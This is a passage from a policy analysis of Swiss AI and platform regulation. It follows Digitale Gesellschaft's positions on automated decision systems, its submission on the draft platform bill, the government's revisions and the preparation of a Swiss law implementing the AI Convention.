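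Targeted changes place the burden where a problem has already appeared. The association's framework would require everyone who uses an ADM system to classify it, including the many whose systems prove harmless. If 100,000 companies each spent half an hour writing the short reason required for a low-risk system, that would total 50,000 working hours. This is a modest burden for each company, and far less than the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, a summary from the Bern University of Applied Sciences, warns that following the EU would lead to dense regulation in Switzerland. That warning applies only in part to the association's proposal, which reserves most duties for high-risk systems.

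Targeted changes also carry less political risk, because a single law containing all the protections could fail in one referendum, while one separate amendment can fail without the others. But each amendment needs its own majority, and people in fields without a strong lobby may wait a long time for protection.

economiesuisse is more convincing on the form of the law than on enforcement. Existing principles already forbid the employer in the example to discriminate against women. What the applicant lacks is information and a realistic chance of proving her case, and more principles would give her neither. Voluntary codes, which the government also plans to encourage, could lead some employers to disclose their software. The employers with most to hide would be the least likely to join.

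### Where AlgorithmWatch agrees and differs

AlgorithmWatch CH, the Swiss branch of AlgorithmWatch, is the association's closest ally on this subject. AlgorithmWatch (2024) also called for legislative measures, three months before the Federal Council's decision. A year earlier, Digitale Gesellschaft had signed joint demands with it that include protection against discrimination, procedural guarantees, and the principle that people keep the final say over automated systems.

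AlgorithmWatch assesses AI policy by its effects on fundamental rights, democracy and sustainability, and it wants the law to promote responsible supply chains, sustainable AI development and a fair market. The association's framework would cover little of this, because its duties begin only when a system affects someone through a decision. It would not cover the electricity a company uses to train a model, or the pay of the workers who label the data. AlgorithmWatch also attaches more importance to impact assessments than the association does.

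Explanations for the lack of regulation also differ. In an interview with Heimann, *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch CH attributes the Swiss delay to intensive lobbying. Sommer and colleagues put more emphasis on the law's focus on individual cases and on operators who have no interest in disclosure. economiesuisse's satisfaction with the decision fits Müller's explanation but does not prove it, because BAKOM also had legal and economic reasons for the middle course, and that course goes further than the status quo.

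## What has it said in consultations since, and where does the law stand?

The government has not published a draft of the law that will implement the AI Convention, so Digitale Gesellschaft has not commented on it. In late October, Swiss IT Magazine still gave spring 2027 as the date for the consultation, and no further change was known by early December.

The association's closest formal contribution so far is its response of 16 February 2026 to the draft Federal Act on Communication Platforms and Search Engines (the platform bill). The bill is sectoral and covers two of the position paper's high-risk examples, news feeds and search engines.

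### How the platform bill came about

According to BAKOM's *Vorentwurf des Bundesgesetzes über Kommunikationsplattformen und Suchmaschinen (VE-KomPG)* (2025), the bill's main aim is to strengthen the rights of people who use very large platforms and search engines. For example, platforms would have to be more open about removing content and blocking accounts. The bill applies only to services that at least 10% of residents use every month, or roughly 900,000 people.

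The Federal Council had a finished draft in April 2025 but decided to hold it back. In a resolution of 10 May 2025, *Selbstbewusstsein statt Ohnmacht*, Digitale Gesellschaft's active members accused the Council of giving in to fear of US economic retaliation. They demanded that the consultation start at once and said that Switzerland should meanwhile adopt at least the provisions of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

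In 2023 the association opposed simply copying the EU's AI Act. That is compatible with its members' later support for the DSA, which they wanted only as a stopgap and which the large platforms already have to follow in the EU. The members' resolution came three months after the Federal Council's decision on AI but does not mention that decision.

The consultation opened on 29 October 2025. Three months later, AlgorithmWatch CH, Digitale Gesellschaft, Stiftung für Konsumentenschutz and Opendata.ch (2026) clearly supported the bill in *Gemeinsam für konstruktive digitale Räume* and asked for improvements. Their first request was that the law leave no gaps for AI.

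The four organisations had asked, as a minimum, for a ban on personalised advertising that uses sensitive data such as health or religion. Eighteen days later, Digitale Gesellschaft asked for a ban on all advertising based on profiling in its own submission, *Stellungnahme zur Vernehmlassung Gesetz über die Kommunikationsplattformen und Suchmaschinen* (2026).

### Which law applies to a chatbot?

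The association doubted that the draft would cover generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. It thought the draft covered them only in part, mainly where a company builds them into a large enough platform. It made four requests:

- The law should expressly cover AI search engines, AI functions in large search engines, and AI applications that people use as search engines, in each case above a certain size.
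- It should cover AI applications built into large social networks, such as Grok on X.
- It should make clear which other generative AI applications it covers.
- The government should take parallel measures for providers outside the law, and coordinate the platform law with future AI rules.

For the first request, the association suggested defining a search engine as a service whose main purpose is to supply information automatically when a user asks for it. Like the position paper's definition of an ADM system, this definition does not depend on the technology used. But it would cover a popular railway timetable app and might not cover a chatbot that people mostly use to draft letters, even if many of them also ask it about an upcoming vote.

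A language model might give people the wrong deadline for posting their ballots. If the answer appears above a large search engine's results, and the law covers such answers, the operator has to consider the risk to votes and elections. If the same answer appears in a separate app with 500,000 users, the provider has no such duty because the app falls below the threshold. Data protection law would still govern how the provider handles users' data, but it hardly helps with a wrong answer that contains no personal data.

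The association expects separate laws to leave gaps like this. It also worries about people who ask chatbots for personal advice in sensitive situations, a use that has little to do with a law on public communication.

The association's own framework might not close the gap either. Sommer and colleagues require a decision that people can recognise as separate and that affects someone's situation. A rejected job application fits this much better than a conversation with a chatbot. Under either approach, covering chatbots would probably require an express rule or a broad reading of "decision".

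### Risks, feeds and data

The draft requires platforms to assess every year the risks they create for fundamental rights, public opinion and public health, but not to act on them. Digitale Gesellschaft called the assessment a core measure and warned that the law could be ineffective without a duty to act. It wanted platforms to reduce the risks and report how they did so, as the DSA requires. It also wanted them to consider people who do not use the platform, and to look at gender-based violence, physical and mental well-being, and disinformation.

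The position paper, by contrast, found no direct advantage in compulsory impact assessments. The difference may be due to the size of the organisations involved, since a yearly assessment is a much larger burden for a municipality than for Google.

For recommender systems, which select and order what users see, the draft requires platforms to disclose the most important parameters. The association wants them to disclose all parameters and their weights, and to let users change the main ones. Each platform would have to offer feeds that:

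- do not use profiling
- do not maximise interaction and attention
- promote a variety of information and opinions

One of these would be the default, so users would have to choose a profiled feed actively.

The association asks less of search engines. It accepts that if they published their ranking rules in full, website owners would tailor their pages to them, which could ruin the results. It also calls full transparency about the parameters behind AI-generated summaries an almost impossible task. The same problem affects the position paper's call for public bodies to publish the coefficients of their high-risk systems. Publishing them is useful for a scoring formula with 20 numbers, but a large language model has billions, and a refused applicant could learn very little from them.

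The draft would also give researchers and civil-society organisations access to platform data, with BAKOM deciding on applications. The association supports this and wants it extended to data journalists and journalism schools. It also wants a right to appeal against refusals and an interface for searching public posts. It says platforms should not be allowed to obstruct lawful research that uses other methods, such as collecting data automatically from their pages. The platform bill would not help researchers investigate suspected bias in hiring software, which can be just as hard to detect from outside.

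### Network blocking and personal fines

If other measures fail, the draft would let BAKOM order telecoms companies to restrict access to an entire platform or search engine. The association rejects this in principle. It argues that blocking would cut off almost a million people from lawful content, possibly because of something as minor as a faulty transparency report. If the power stays in the law, the association wants a judge to decide whether to use it.

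The draft already allows penalties of up to 6% of a company's average worldwide turnover. The association would add fines of up to 250,000 francs for board members, managers and others responsible in practice who break the law intentionally or negligently.

This is hard to reconcile with the position paper, which proposes penalising only organisations so that companies cannot shift the blame to individual employees. The association now describes personal fines under the Data Protection Act as very effective, but gives no evidence. Its proposal is aimed mainly at decision-makers, but "in practice responsible" could also describe a lower-ranking employee.

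### What the government changed

The Federal Council presented the results on 14 October 2026. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will mehr Jugendschutz in geplanter Plattformregulierung* (2023) gives the figures: 136 respondents supported the bill, 53 opposed it, 13 were neutral and 12 took no position. Twenty-two cantons welcomed it. Google and Meta opposed it, as did the SVP, the FDP and the EDU, which together hold nearly half the seats in the National Council. The bill could therefore face more opposition in parliament than the consultation suggests.

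The Federal Council kept most of the draft but made some changes that the association had asked for, at least in part:

| The association's request | The Federal Council's plan |
| --- | --- |
| Cover AI search engines | Yes, expressly |
| Let users report all unlawful content | Yes |
| Require platforms to reduce the risks they find | Only for risks to minors |
| Ban personalised advertising | Only for minors |
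| Put some duties on smaller services | No, the 10% threshold remains |

The association's influence is difficult to judge. In its covering letter, the government had asked about a broader reporting procedure and protection for minors, so both ideas were already under consideration. Its questions did not mention AI search engines, so that change is more likely to have come from the responses, though not necessarily from the association's.

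In its podcast episode of 18 October, *NP086 Gesundheitsdossier, Plattformregulierung, Kolibri-KI* (2026), Digitale Gesellschaft called the decision the next tiny step towards regulating platforms. Olivia Ruffiner was also disappointed. Her Bilanz commentary, *Plattformregulierung* (2026), describes the revised draft as still weak, with a large gap in its rules on risk.

Hediger reports in *Bundesrat will Jugendschutz ausbauen* that the communications ministry has until the end of June 2027 to prepare the bill for parliament. The consultation on the AI law, which the Federal Office of Justice is drafting, will have opened only shortly before then. Parliament may therefore have to decide which AI systems count as search engines before it knows what duties other AI systems will have. This timetable will make it hard to meet the association's request for coordination.

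### Preparing the AI law

Work on the AI Convention has so far relied on less formal exchanges. The Federal Office of Justice held its workshop on 27 October 2025. Digitale Gesellschaft was on the participant list, but no record of what it said there has been found.

The Swiss Federal Administration's preparatory material sets out nine themes: impact assessments, red lines, democracy, equality and non-discrimination, automated individual decisions, technical standards and codes of conduct, supervision, transparency, and innovation and research. None of these is a sector such as health or transport. Several match the association's main demands.

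The justice office asked whether Switzerland should ban certain uses of AI, such as emotion recognition and social scoring. It considered a public-sector ban largely symbolic, because the constitution already forbids the state to restrict fundamental rights without a legal basis or to violate their core, and parliament could repeal a ban in an ordinary statute at any time. Alternatively, the law could allow certain uses only where parliament has passed a statute for them. The constitutional limits do not bind private companies, so a private-sector ban would require explicit new rules.

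The office's analysis supports new legislation most clearly for those of the association's proposed bans that would apply to employers and other private operators. But "symbolic" seems too strong a word for bans in the public sector, because an explicit ban would save people from having to sue over whether a particular police system violates the core of a right. The office also wants any ban to be legally clear, which favours a list of banned uses over the association's general test for unacceptable risk.

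**Automated individual decisions.** The association wants Article 21 of the Data Protection Act changed. The draft platform bill provides for a qualified person to oversee the handling of complaints, and in its response to the bill, the association also asks that this person have enough time and expertise to question the software. A similar rule in the AI law would make it harder for employers to avoid Article 21 with a token human check.

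The association wants a single independent authority to supervise ADM systems, but it welcomed BAKOM, an office within a ministry, as the supervisor for platforms. Its main concern was that the five to ten additional full-time posts planned are too few. It also suggested an advisory council with members from civil society, business and science. So the association can accept a sectoral authority that has relevant experience. But an AI search engine might then answer to BAKOM for its effect on public opinion and to the data protection commissioner for its use of personal data, and the law would have to settle which of them takes the lead.

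The justice office and the association are furthest apart on impact assessments. The office regards a duty to assess AI systems before use as the core of risk management under the Convention. The existing data protection impact assessment is not enough, because it does not apply to systems that use no personal data and does not directly cover discrimination by private parties.

Experience with that assessment also shows the risk of relying on self-declaration. Companies decide for themselves whether their data processing carries a high risk. They very rarely consult the commissioner, since they can ask their own data protection adviser instead, and there is no direct penalty for skipping the assessment. The commissioner can order one and threaten a fine, but only after hearing about the case. The association's proposal would add direct penalties but has the same weakness.

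### Voluntary measures come first

In 2026 the government's published work focused on non-binding measures. On 10 February the Digital Switzerland Advisory Board, where members of the government meet people from business, academia and civil society, discussed voluntary commitments, codes of ethics and standards. The media and energy industries presented their thoughts on self-regulation.

According to the Swiss federal government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), participants broadly welcomed the combination of binding law and voluntary measures, because legislation takes years and voluntary measures can start sooner. The announcement names no civil-society organisations, so it does not show whether Digitale Gesellschaft attended or agreed.

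On 28 October the Federal Council took note of the interim results, which consist of two documents. The first is a survey of current and planned measures in each sector, based on questions to all federal offices. The second is a guide for industry associations and companies that want to write a voluntary AI code. The public has not yet seen a draft of the binding rules.

Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) also mentions a survey to show where public authorities use AI and where risks exist. This is closer to the public registers that the association and its allies called for in 2023, but authorities would have to keep a register current, while a single survey soon becomes outdated.

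### Parliament and the Geneva summit

Switzerland will host an international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that National Council members from all parliamentary groups want the summit to focus on global AI risks. They are pressing the Federal Council to work towards minimum standards for the most capable models.

The Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories went further, with a motion to use the summit to start negotiating a binding treaty on severe risks from such models. The Federal Council partly shares the concern but rejected the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Parliament can still adopt it.

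About 30 of the 246 members of parliament have also formed a group on AI. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) describes it as a cross-party effort to bring practical knowledge into parliament before it decides on the rules. Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party chairs the group, and the software company Salesforce and the user association SwissAI support it. The group plans to consult experts from society as well as business and science, which could give Digitale Gesellschaft a chance to contribute.

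The cross-party calls may help the association less than they appear to. They concern severe risks from a few very capable models, while the position paper is mostly about ordinary systems that rank job applicants or assess claims for social assistance. A member of parliament could support a treaty on those severe risks and still see no need for new Swiss rules on ordinary systems.
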